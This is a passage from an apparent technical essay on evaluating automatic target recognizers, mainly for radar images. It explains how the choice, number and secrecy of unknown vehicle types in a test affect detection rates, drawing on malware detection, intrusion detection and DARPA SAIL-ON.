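The premise about developers is true for some kinds of test set but probably not for others. Developers who use random noise, unrelated objects or rendered vehicles on unfamiliar ground as unknowns are likely to get high detection rates. Some reasonable decisions also remove hard cases, such as Inkawhich's decision to leave out the simulated tanks.

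Target types withheld from the library are often much harder to detect than other unknowns. In the common MSTAR split, two of the three unknowns have a closely related type in the library, and withheld types were the hardest unknowns for Inkawhich's fully trained classifier. A real opponent may field many objects that look less like the library than these withheld types do, such as a tank under a large metal shell.

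A developer could therefore argue that the test understates detection in the field, and the covariance formula allows this. If the shares in the worked example are swapped, so that near unknowns make up 60 percent of the test and 10 percent of the field, the detection rate is 62 percent in the test and 89 percent in the field. A recognizer that does badly on withheld relatives might then be good enough for the field.

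This is a strong objection to any claim that tests always overstate detection, but it depends in part on the measured rate for the withheld types being sound. If unfamiliar ground helped the recognizer reject the T-72, the test could contain hard vehicles and still inflate the score.

The opponent's vehicles also have to be easier to reject, and a developer can't assume they are without knowing at least roughly what the opponent owns. Vietnam's XCB-01 resembles the BMP-1 even though it isn't meant to deceive, and decoy makers deliberately copy real weapons.

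Finally, the opponent must not be able to shift far toward the vehicles that the recognizer misses. Such a shift always lowers the field detection rate, but not necessarily below the test rate. If the test consisted entirely of near unknowns with a detection rate of 45 percent, and the opponent owned only the far and middling kinds, even its best choice would leave the field rate at 85 percent.

A test built from rendered or unrelated objects will therefore probably overstate detection. One built from withheld relatives could overstate or understate it, and the developer can determine which only with information about the opponent's equipment.

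### Tuning against the same unknowns

A test can also become too easy after the developer chooses the unknowns, even if their shares exactly match those in the field. Each time the developer adjusts the recognizer, runs the test and keeps whatever raises the score, the recognizer becomes better suited to those particular unknowns, as it does when the developer sets the threshold on them.

Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a recognizer, each of which would detect 70 percent of all unknowns of the relevant kinds. On the few types in the test, their measured rates scatter around 70 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer should expect the best version to score about 79 percent. On new types, that version's rate would fall back to 70 percent, because it was no better than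 the others.

With 100 versions, the expected best score is 82 or 83 percent. Versions of one recognizer are usually similar, so their scores are correlated and the real effect is smaller. Collecting more images of the same types does not remove the effect, because a version may work well on those types but not on others.

A whole field can tune in the same way. If many teams try methods on the same MSTAR split and publish mainly those that beat earlier scores, the published scores will rise partly through selection, even if each team runs its own test only once.

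Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured a more direct form of the problem. Researchers often used two datasets, a library and a set of outliers, and used the same outlier set for tuning and testing. Shafaei and colleagues added another outlier set:

1. Train a classifier on images from the library.
2. Choose the threshold and other settings that best separate held-back library images from outlier set V.
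3. Test on new library images and on outlier set T, which played no part in the earlier steps.

They repeated this for 308 combinations of library, V and T for each method, using common photograph and character datasets as well as random noise. Each test weighted library images and outliers equally, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

One method was an ordinary classifier trained to tell the library from V. It was nearly perfect on V but averaged 68 percent accuracy on T, because it had learned what V looked like, much as a recognizer can learn what in-library confusers look like. Shafaei and colleagues found that the methods with the most freedom to adapt to V generally had the most exaggerated scores.

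The two-dataset test could also rank the wrong method first. The ordinary classifier looked nearly perfect on V, but ODIN, which rescales the softmax scores after slightly altering the image, did best on T, and even it averaged below 80 percent. The networks are old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current recognizers, but a newer network can also learn the peculiarities of the outliers used to tune it.

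Some later researchers adopted this procedure. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) tunes each method on one outlier set and reports the average over the others, with five networks for each case. A survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), gives as a key principle that outliers used in training must not share classes with the test unknowns. It also notes that methods trained on outliers generally perform better but are sensitive to which outliers the developer picks.

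Using different classes for tuning and testing may not be enough if both sets come from the same source, such as the same simulator. Genç and colleagues tuned and tested on separate images, but some of both came from the same collections. For the two CIFAR libraries, for example, they tuned on images from TinyImageNet, which also supplies part of the near test set. They used these images only to choose between two formulas for the novelty score, so tuning could do little to raise the results.

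### Which unknowns a recognizer can learn to reject

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no training method can guarantee that a recognizer will learn to reject every unknown. The developer's choice of unknowns therefore still matters, even with better methods. The paper extends their earlier work, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022.

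Their setting matches the developer's. The training method A receives n library images, S, and no unknowns. The recognizer it produces, A(S), then faces a mixture of library objects and unknowns. Let R be the recognizer's average error on that mixture, and R* the lowest error that any recognizer of the permitted design could achieve. Detection is "learnable" for a collection of situations if some method satisfies

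average of R(A(S)) − R* ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) falls to zero as n grows

in every situation in the collection. A situation consists of a library, a set of unknowns and the proportion in which they appear. The bound ε(n) has to be the same for all of them, so a method cannot pass by doing well on most unknowns and failing on a few.

If the collection includes every possible situation, no method works. The main obstacle is overlap, meaning images that could show either a library object or an unknown one. The best policy is to accept such images when nearly all the objects come from the library and to reject them when nearly all are unknown. The developer's library images are the same in both situations, so training on them cannot determine which policy to use. A decoy creates this overlap if its image matches a real launcher's.

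Removing the overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues show that even if no image could belong to both groups, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible images is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that the guarantee probably has no practical value.

Fang and colleagues' more useful result applies to a developer with a limited number of possible libraries. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each library, a single recognizer can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on the library and on every set of unknowns in the collection. They call this condition compatibility. They conclude that detection is learnable when the unknown images clearly differ from the library in both content and style. An opponent can make compatibility impossible by adding one close lookalike to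 the collection.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic result by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the number of training images needed may depend on the library. Detection is still not always learnable if known and unknown images merely don't overlap, but it is learnable if a distance greater than some fixed τ separates them. Their method then amounts to accepting an image only if it is within τ of a training image. No unknown image can be that close, and with enough training images, nearly all images of library objects will be.

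The guarantee holds only when the unknowns are more than τ from the library. A developer can choose test unknowns that meet this condition, but an opponent's targets may not meet it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do well because the data and the benchmarks have "certain good properties". A wide separation between known and unknown images would be one such property.

Neither paper estimates how far a test overstates detection in the field. A recognizer can do very well on a particular set of unknowns without contradicting the theorems. But a developer who claims that a recognizer detects unknowns in general must assume something about which unknowns will appear, and a high test score does not show that the assumption is true.

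### Two tests from computer security

Computer security has better data on the gap, because attackers keep changing their methods and researchers can collect the new attacks. In 1998 DARPA sponsored a test of intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe the test in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the network of a small Air Force base and launched more than 300 attacks on it. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labeled, and then two weeks of unlabeled traffic that included new types of attack.

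At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63 to 93 percent of old attacks, depending on the category. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in two categories, those that disable a service and those that let an outsider into a machine. A test with only old attacks would not have revealed this weakness.

The results for old and new attacks together show how much similarity mattered.

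| Attack category | Attacks in the test | Detected by the best systems | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the network for weaknesses | 17 | about 90 to 97% | similar to the old ones |
| Ordinary user takes full control | 38 | about 60 to 70% | left similar traces |
| Disabling a service | 43 | 65% | several missed by almost every system |
| Outsider gains access | 22 | under 35% | used different services and methods |

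The intrusion detectors caught new attacks that resembled old ones and missed those that didn't, because most of the detectors had rules for known attacks and an unfamiliar attack triggered none of them. A recognizer, by contrast, learns which vehicles to accept and rejects objects that are unfamiliar, so it usually has more trouble with unknowns that resemble the vehicles it knows.

An attack that resembles normal traffic is a closer parallel to a missile launcher disguised as a truck. The testers developed their novel attacks by looking for weaknesses that nobody had exploited. One attack sent commands through what looked like ordinary web browsing, and Lippmann and colleagues report that it was difficult to detect among so much real browsing.

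The other example is malicious Android apps. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that published F1 scores of up to 0.99 were inflated, partly because researchers divided old and new apps at random into training and test data. F1 combines the share of malicious apps caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Malicious apps come in families of close relatives, so a random division puts members of almost every family into the training data.

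Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, tested two detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin, on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10 percent of them malicious. Drebin is a simple linear classifier, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same information about each app.

| Division of the data | F1, Drebin | F1, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random, all five years mixed | 0.85 | 0.84 |
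| Train on 2014, test on 2015 to 2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The scores roughly halved when the detectors were tested on later apps. Harmless apps and Android itself had also changed, and the detectors in the second row were trained on only one year of data, so attackers don't account for the whole drop.

Kan and colleagues also require the share of malicious apps in a test to match the estimated share in the wild. This is the same correction as choosing test shares so that w equals 1, but they apply it to malicious and harmless apps rather than to kinds of malicious app. When they raised the malicious share of the later test apps from 10 to 90 percent, Drebin's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.53 with the same training data.

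The fall in F1 is probably a poor estimate of the gap for military recognizers, because an attacker can change an app in minutes and quickly learn whether it still evades detection, while an army has to build, move and maintain its vehicles. Both examples support the narrower point that a system can do well on variations of what its developers had seen and much worse on what opponents produced later or testers designed to evade it.

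### Whether rankings survive, and what remains unmeasured for military recognizers

Even when the percentages are too high, the test sometimes still picks the best method. Drebin scored higher than DeepDrebin under both divisions of the data, and on ImageNet-200, Genç and colleagues found that four ways of training a network ranked in the same order for near unknowns as for far ones. A method that detects every kind of unknown at a higher rate than another will score higher on any mix of them.

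When each of two methods is better on some kinds of unknowns, the mix of kinds determines which method ranks higher. Suppose method A has the detection rates from the worked example (98, 85 and 45 percent) and method B detects 90 percent of far, 80 percent of middling and 70 percent of near unknowns. A detects more unknowns overall in the test (89 percent against 85), but B detects more in the field (75 percent against 62).

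Such reversals occur. On CIFAR-100, a training method called triplet loss ranked last of four on near unknowns, 4 AUROC points behind standard training, but tied with standard training for first on far unknowns. A developer who tested only on far unknowns would have had no reason to avoid it. Rankings are least reliable when some methods have adapted to the test unknowns more than others, as the ordinary classifier had in the experiment by Shafaei and colleagues.

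Operators need a realistic detection rate, not just a correct ranking, to judge how far to trust a library name and to decide whether a person must check each identification. If they believe the recognizer rejects 89 percent of unknowns when it actually rejects 62 percent, they will expect less than a third of the misnamed vehicles they get.

The public radar experiments cannot supply that rate. Inkawhich, Flynn and colleagues, and the many papers that split MSTAR measure detection on unknowns that researchers chose. None compares it with detection on unknowns that an opponent fielded, so the size of the gap for those recognizers is unknown. Armed forces that use recognizers could make the comparison from their own records, but they would have good reasons not to publish it.

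To measure the gap, a tester would have to freeze a recognizer and its threshold, record its detection rate on the developer's unknowns, and then run it on images of objects the opponent later fielded. Someone would also have to establish what each object was, from wreckage, captured vehicles or other sensors. The sample would have to include objects the recognizer had labeled as library targets, because checking only the rejected ones would leave out every unknown it failed to detect.

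## How many unknown types a test needs

Even a tester who picks unknowns without bias may pick too few. Support for a claim that a recognizer rejects new vehicle types depends on how many unknown types were in the test, not how many images. A thousand images of one truck show how the recognizer handles that truck, but very little about how it would handle a different vehicle.

Testers have usually counted images. Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, gives the usual confidence interval for a measured rate p, which at the 95 percent level is

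p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of opportunities for the event, so each image counts as one opportunity. The formula treats images as independent. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) similarly calls MSTAR suitable for testing recognizers partly because "the number of images is statistically significant".

### Images of one type tend to share a result

All images of a withheld type show the same basic shape. In MSTAR they often show the same individual vehicle on the same grass, from slightly different angles. A recognizer that accepts one image of a BTR-70 will probably accept the next one too.

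Lee and Kim ran the same detectors five times, withholding a different set of MSTAR types each time. One detector used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from a library type's average, allowing for how much that type's images vary. Another measured how weakly an image's features correlated with those of library images.

| Withheld types | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, correlation |
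|---|---|---|
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23/4 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23/4 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| All except 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

With this many images, chance would move each AUROC by only about 0.01 if the images were independent, but changing the withheld types moved it by up to 0.47. Part of that change arises because the library changes along with the unknowns. Still, a tester who used only one of these sets would not have seen the variation.

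In Shaya's experiment with missing angles, naming accuracy at the 30° gap ranged from 18.5 to 40.5 percent, depending mostly on which ten types were missing. Retraining from a different random start changed the pooled accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

Detection rates for each withheld type would be more informative than results for whole sets, but radar papers rarely seem to report them. Flynn and colleagues give one AUROC for all their confusers, and Inkawhich averages results over random draws of three types.

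### Converting images into independent ones

The within-type correlation r measures how far images of a type share a result. Score each image 1 if the recognizer rejects it and 0 if it accepts it. Then r is the correlation between the scores of two images of the same type. It is 0 if the type makes no difference, and 1 if the recognizer rejects either every image of a type or none. If p is the average detection rate, then

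r = variance of the detection rate between types / (p(1 − p))

Suppose three equally common types have detection rates of 98, 85 and 45 percent. The average is 76 percent, the variance is 0.051, and r is 0.051 / 0.182, or 0.28.

For n images with m of each type, the number of independent images that would give an equally precise average is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes the divisor, called the design effect, to Kish's work on survey sampling. It also cites Hurlbert's term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for the mistake of treating repeated measurements of one unit as separate units.

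Lee and Kim's test data include 587 images of the BMP-2, 582 of the T-72 and 195 of the BTR-70. That makes 1,364 images, or about 455 per type. Nobody seems to have published r for a radar recognizer's rejections, so the value of 0.3 here is an assumption:

1,364 / (1 + 454 × 0.3) = 9.9

The 1,364 images therefore count as about 10 independent ones. This figure is approximate because the formula assumes groups of equal size. Allowing for the smaller number of BTR-70 images lowers it to about 9.

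If the measured detection rate were 80 percent, the usual formula would give a margin of error of 2 points with n = 1,364, but 25 points with n = 10. More images of the same three types would not help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of types divided by r, which is 10 here. The common MSTAR split has only 587 test images of these types, which also have an effective sample size of about 10.

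Spreading the same number of images over more types does help. With r still at 0.3, 600 images could give:

| Types | Images of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 10 |
| 10 | 60 | 32 |
| 60 | 10 | 162 |

A new type usually costs far more than another image of an old one, so a tight budget pushes testers toward the top row.

Researchers who test language models have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage of text. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions as a sample from a much larger hypothetical pool and corrects the error bars for the grouping. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, 9.3, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones.

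Miller's correction needs many groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that the corrected intervals still contained the true rate too rarely. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum, and a radar test with three withheld types has far fewer.

### What zero failures among 3, 10 or 59 types can prove

Testers can avoid estimating r by scoring types instead of images. They first define failure, for example as the recognizer rejecting fewer than 80 percent of a type's images at the fixed threshold. Then they draw k types at random and count the failures.

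Suppose a share f of all types in the population would fail. If the population is large, the chance that none of the k types fails is (1 − f)^k. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of f that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − f)^k = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For three types, the cube root of 0.05 is 0.368, so f is 0.632.

| Types tested, none failed | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
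|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A recognizer that succeeds on three types could therefore still fail on most new types. Ramamoorthy and Casasent used four confusers, two standard and two new. Even if those four were a random sample and a recognizer passed on all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 53 percent.

The usual confidence interval is unsuitable here because its width shrinks to zero when every item passes, which, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, makes the result look certain when it isn't. They consider the exact calculation used for the bounds above somewhat too cautious in general. Their Bayesian alternative starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, and gives bounds of 53, 24 and just under 5 percent for 3, 10 and 59 types.

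A test with 59 types is also hard to pass. Even if only 2 percent of all types would fail, a random draw of 59 has a 70 percent chance of including at least one of them. One failure raises the upper bound to about 8 percent. To allow for one failure and keep an upper bound of 5 percent, a tester needs 93 types.

Each type also needs enough images to show whether the recognizer fails on it. With ten independent images, a type whose true detection rate is 90 percent would score below 80 percent about 7 percent of the time. Among 59 such types, about four would score below 80 percent by chance.

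### Types drawn from the wrong population

These bounds apply only to the population from which the tester drew the types. If a recognizer passes on 59 randomly chosen types of civilian truck, the result supports a claim about civilian trucks. Testing more truck types would tighten the bound, but it would not reduce the selection bias if the recognizer will face decoys and armored vehicles.

Suppose a tester draws 59 types at random from a catalog that contains half of the types an opponent could field, and none fails. At most about 5 percent of the catalog would fail, but every type missing from it might. The upper bound on the failure rate across all the opponent's types is therefore 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 100, or about 53 percent. Testing every type in the catalog would only lower it to 50 percent.

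Most tests don't draw types at random from any population. Higdon notes that testers decide what to collect largely based on the targets a recognizer is meant to recognize, so the unknowns may be whatever else is available. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which is about identifying drones by their radio signals, uses one fixed split of 18 known and 6 unknown types so that others can reproduce it. It calls random selection of the unknowns an important next step.

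Testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a separate type. MSTAR has eleven T-72 vehicles, and counting each as a type would raise k without adding much variety. A recognizer may also tend to pass or fail on all types built on the same chassis, in which case 59 types from a few families provide less evidence than 59 unrelated ones.

A bound on the share of types that a recognizer fails on may not hold for the share of encounters, because an opponent may use those types more than others. A tester who can estimate how often each type will appear can draw types in proportion to those estimates, so that the bound applies to encounters.

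### The average, the spread and the worst type

Suppose two recognizers face the same ten randomly drawn types, with failure again defined as a detection rate below 80 percent.

| | Even recognizer | Uneven recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rates | 89% for all ten types | 95% for nine types, 35% for one |
| Average over types | 89% | 89% |
| Worst type | 89% | 35% |
| Upper bound on the share of types that would fail | 26% | 39% |

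The average catch rate doesn't show how the types differ, but it is still the right figure for predicting how many unknowns the recognizer will catch if the opponent uses the types about equally often. If the test has more images of some types than of others, the tester should average the rates for the types, since pooling the images would give the types with more images extra weight.

A random-effects model also estimates how much detection rates vary between types. It treats the tested types as a sample from a wider population, in which each type t has its own detection rate θ_t. Bowyer and colleagues use the model

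θ_t ~ Beta(dp, d(1 − p))

rejected images of type t ~ Binomial(m_t, θ_t)

where p is the average rate, m_t is the number of images of type t, and a larger d means that the types are more alike. The within-type correlation is r = 1 / (d + 1). With p at 80 percent and d at 2.5, r is 0.29. The model then predicts a detection rate above 95 percent for about a third of new types and below 50 percent for about 12 percent of them. An operator would learn more from those two figures than from the 80 percent average.

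In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian version of this model gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. They simulated the data from the same model, which gave it an advantage, but it generally did at least as well as the standard method when they varied the assumptions. With three types, the data contain so little information about d that the answer depends heavily on the tester's prior assumptions.

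Simpler methods also work poorly with only three types. For detection rates of 98, 85 and 45 percent, a standard interval based on the spread between types is 76 ± 69 percent, which extends far above 100. *evalci* (2026) describes software that estimates error by repeatedly resampling whole groups. Types are the right groups to resample here, but resampling these three can never produce an average below 45 percent, so the estimate leaves out the possibility that most new types are worse than any in the test.

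Reporting a recognizer's score on its worst type makes sense when an opponent can switch to whatever the recognizer misses. The score should appear with the number of types tested, because a developer could get a better score by testing fewer types. If the recognizer would fail on 10 percent of types, a random test of three types includes a failure 27 percent of the time, and a test of 30 types does so 96 percent of the time.

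Testing more types also makes it less likely that a new type will score below the worst one tested. If we ignore ties and measurement error, a new type from the same population has a 1 in k + 1 chance of scoring below all k tested types, which is 25 percent for three types and 9 percent for ten. Readers can calculate any of these figures from a table that gives each type's detection rate and its number of images and vehicles.

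### When the requirement is a fixed list of threats

A contract might require the recognizer to reject only twelve named vehicle types. If the tester has all twelve, a developer could object that they are the whole population, so a bound on the share of other types the recognizer would fail to reject is irrelevant.

This objection is correct. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and others showing that the need to adjust for groups depends on how the researcher sampled them, not only on whether results within a group are correlated. If the three types with rates of 98, 85 and 45 percent are the complete list, and the test has 200 independent images of each, the margin of error for their average is about 3 points. It is 69 points if the three types are a sample from a wider population.

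Testing part of a fixed list gives a much tighter bound on failures than testing the same number of types from an unlimited population. Suppose a tester draws nine of the twelve types at random and none fails. If two of the twelve would fail, the chance that the draw missed both is 10 / 220, or 4.5 percent. The tester can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that at most one type on the list would fail. For an unlimited population, nine successes would only show, at the same confidence, that at most 28 percent of types would fail.

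However, the images of each listed type still have to represent that type. If all 200 T-72 images show one tank, they measure only how the recognizer handles that tank in that collection. To support a claim about T-72s in general, the test must include several T-72s, with different equipment and on different ground. The number of tanks then limits the precision, just as the number of types did.

A fixed list also lets a developer who has images of all twelve vehicles train on them as in-library confusers. That may be the best way to meet the requirement, but the test would then not measure how the recognizer handles a thirteenth type.

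## Who chooses the unknowns and who gets to see them

A developer who also builds the test can tune the recognizer to the test's unknowns, pick easy ones and leave out those an opponent will field. Program managers can limit this by giving other people control over the test. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes how competitive tests become unfair when one developer influences the test site or target set, takes the test more often than its rivals, or has already seen some of the supposedly blind data. The same advantages inflate the score when only one developer takes the test.

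### Four ways to limit the developer's control

| Method | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sequestration: developers never see the test data | tuning to the test images | easy or unrepresentative unknowns |
| Independent selection: someone with no stake in the score picks the unknowns | the developer's preference for easy unknowns | gaps in what anyone can obtain and measure |
| Threat-informed selection: the types come from intelligence about an opponent | known differences between the test and the opponent's equipment | equipment that intelligence missed, and later changes in its use |
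| Red-team selection: an opposing team searches for unknowns that the recognizer accepts | the assumption that opponents ignore the recognizer's errors | uncertainty about how common the errors are |

If testers sequester the data, developers cannot look at a BTR-70 that the recognizer accepted and adjust the recognizer until it rejects that vehicle. But they can still keep whichever version scores best, so testers also have to limit the number of scored attempts. Sequestration doesn't change which types are in the set either, so if a developer supplies only easy types, the test remains easy.

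An independent tester has no reason to prefer easy vehicle types but has to get vehicles from the same places as everyone else. According to the chapter, data collection is often the main cost of developing a recognizer, and the expenses can include flight hours, drivers and the rental of foreign military vehicles. A tester with a small budget may end up with the same trucks and old Soviet armor that the developer would have used.

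For threat-informed selection, intelligence staff list what an opponent owns, is building or imitates with decoys, and estimate how often each type will appear. Testers must then decide how much of this to share with developers. According to the chapter, it is reasonable to give developers information about enemy forces, since operators will have it too. But a developer who learns that a type will appear can add it to the library or train on it as a confuser, which means it is no longer unknown.

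A cut-off date would solve this. Developers could use everything known up to that date, and testers would choose unknowns from equipment that became known afterward. Time-ordered tests of Android malware detectors work the same way. With a cut-off in August 2025, China's Type 100 tank would be a fair unknown.

Exclusion rules can undo careful selection of the unknowns. According to the chapter, testers may choose not to count a miss against a recognizer when the target is out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. If they apply the same rule to unknowns, they remove from the test the vehicles that an opponent has tried hardest to conceal.

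A red team plays the observant opponent. It studies the recognizer's answers and looks for unknown objects that the recognizer labels with a library name, perhaps by altering a 3D model, rebuilding a decoy or trying many existing vehicles. The team probably has better access to the recognizer than a real opponent would, and it may find shapes that no army could use. Testers can make such shapes less likely by holding the team to an opponent's limits on cost, materials and mobility.

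### MSTAR's secret test conditions

The US Air Force planned some separation between developers and testers early in the MSTAR program. *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1995) describes two teams at the Air Force's Wright Laboratory, one developing algorithms and one evaluating performance. The report gives technical background and was not the official evaluation plan.

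The separation was only partial. Both contractors and the government would evaluate the contractors' work. For features, such as the bright points a recognizer extracts from an image, the evaluation team expected to do little more than make spot checks, fill gaps, resolve conflicting results and run "those tests that especially need independence."

He, Fu and Fu (2023), in *Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation Method Development*, summarize the scheme that MSTAR used, citing a 1997 paper by Ross and others. It distinguishes four sets of conditions:

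- operating conditions, which are everything the recognizer may face in real use
- test conditions, the part of the operating conditions that a test covers
- training conditions, those represented in the training images
- modeled conditions, those covered by the target models of a recognizer that predicts what a target should look like

The Air Force Research Laboratory also divided operating conditions into standard and extended ones. Extended conditions can differ from standard ones in target type, background or viewing geometry. Developers generally get some of the standard-condition data for training and checking their own work, while testers keep the extended-condition data secret for the evaluation. Testing on the extended-condition data measures what the program called extensibility, or how well a recognizer performs outside the standard conditions. He and colleagues caution that accuracy,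 robustness and extensibility together reflect only part of a recognizer's usefulness.

Keeping the test conditions secret prevents developers from tuning the recognizer to them. The test measures rejection of unknown targets only if the secret data include target types outside the recognizer's library. Otherwise, it measures whether the recognizer can still identify familiar targets under changed conditions, such as a new depression angle or a T-72 carrying fuel barrels.

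Three papers document the program's practice. In 1998, Mossing and Ross studied how sensitive recognizers were to the extended conditions, and Ross, Worrell and others proposed standard experiments for the public MSTAR images. In 1999, Ross and Mossing described the evaluation methodology as a whole.

Researchers who use the public release have the test images as well as the training images. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf object that this makes evaluation unrealistic and leaves it unclear how well the methods would work on test sets nobody has seen. They also count more than 17 versions of the standard-condition test and more than 33 of the extended-condition test, so a team can choose among dozens of setups after seeing how its method does on each.

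### Hidden novelties in SAIL-ON

In SAIL-ON, a research program on AI systems that face unexpected changes, DARPA had people other than the AI developers choose the test novelties and kept the novelties hidden from the developers. DARPA's announcement of the program (2019) gave "an adversary's surprise actions" as one example of what troops have to react to. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticized research in which the people developing a solution also create the novelty that tests it. DARPA asked for separate proposals for software that generates novelties and for AI systems that respond to them. It told the teams building the generators that, above all, neither the AI systems nor their developers should be able to predict the novelties easily.

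The program ran until 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) report in *Introduction to open-world AI* that ten teams designed AI agents and six evaluated them, with a firewall between the two groups. The agents worked in several domains, including image recognition, Minecraft and Monopoly. Each trial began with ordinary examples and switched to novel ones at a point unknown to the agent. A trial counted as correctly detected if the agent reported novelty only after the switch.

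In the Monopoly evaluations described in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025), the evaluators released one novelty generator for developers to practice with and kept another secret for testing. The public generator could add dice, recolor properties or stretch a tax square over five spaces. The evaluators used about 45 to 50 novelties and ran several tournaments for each. They occasionally released a few they had already used, then based the next evaluation on the rest.

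They also relied on developers not to let their agents use clues in the software itself, such as the format of a message, to detect a change. A radar test has similar clues in file names, image headers and chip sizes, and testers can remove most of them by processing every image the same way.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, give results for an agent that did better than its competitors on most measures. An independent evaluator ran trials of 100 games each, with one hidden change per trial. The agent correctly detected the change in these shares of trials:

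| Kind of change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | 40% | 47% | 48% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Changed layout or color groups | 52% | 32% | 32% |

The unweighted average of the nine figures is 56 percent, and they range from 32 to 90 percent. The evaluators' difficulty labels were also unreliable for detection, since the agent detected "hard" new classes slightly more often than "easy" ones. Holder and colleagues conclude from the program that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. An independent tester who tries to balance easy and hard unknowns may therefore get the mix wrong.

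*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes a later evaluation in which the developers knew nothing about the novelties and the evaluators knew nothing about the agent's design. The evaluators used more than 60 novelties in at least 600 tournaments. The agent detected the novelty in every trial in eight of nine groups and in 80 percent of trials in the ninth, with no false alarms. It missed some novelties because they appeared only after an action that the agent did not always take, such as acquiring every green property.

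The large rise from the 2021 scores does not measure progress, because the evaluators had used different categories of novelty. The groups were also small, with about seven novelties each if the evaluators spread them evenly. Success on all seven in a random sample is still consistent with failure on up to 35 percent of such novelties.

Testers can infer little about recognizers from the percentages, because a Monopoly agent can watch many games before it reports a change, while a recognizer has to judge each object. They can still borrow the design, but it has a gap. The evaluation teams chose novelties to cover an agreed list of categories, which developers knew, without using intelligence about an opponent or searching for novelties that a particular agent missed.

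SAIL-ON also had a military test domain. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) scores an agent 1 if it destroys the target in time without friendly casualties, and 0.5 if it fails to destroy the target but has no casualties, on the reasoning that it detected the novelty well enough to abort the mission. Both scores count as accurate detection, which is questionable because an agent could succeed without noticing that anything had changed. Holder and colleagues report that some agents coped with novelty because their approach did not depend on the details that changed. The military test also uses the correctly-detected-trial measure, which avoids this problem. A recognizer test should likewise score the rejection itself, since a mission can succeed even if the recognizer misnames a vehicle.

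### What official rules require

Official rules are less specific than either program. The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, requires realistic testing to show that they work as intended against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. The systems must also be robust enough to minimize failures that could lead to unintended engagements. A recognizer that labels an unknown vehicle as an enemy tank could cause such a failure, so the directive gives testers a reason to include unknown targets. But it does not set a detection rate for them or specify who should choose them. A recognizer that only labels images for analysts may also fall outside its scope.

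Two other documents apply to more than weapons. Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024, and the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems that December. Any of these rules may have changed since, so a test report should state which version it followed.

### What secrecy, disclosure and red teams cost

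Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding SAIL-ON's novelties made it hard for peer reviewers to verify results, but consider the secrecy essential. Even Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, whose agent did best, could not say which novelties it had missed. An outsider cannot tell whether a sequestered test was hard, whether its backgrounds revealed which targets were unknown, or whether the testers mislabeled a vehicle.

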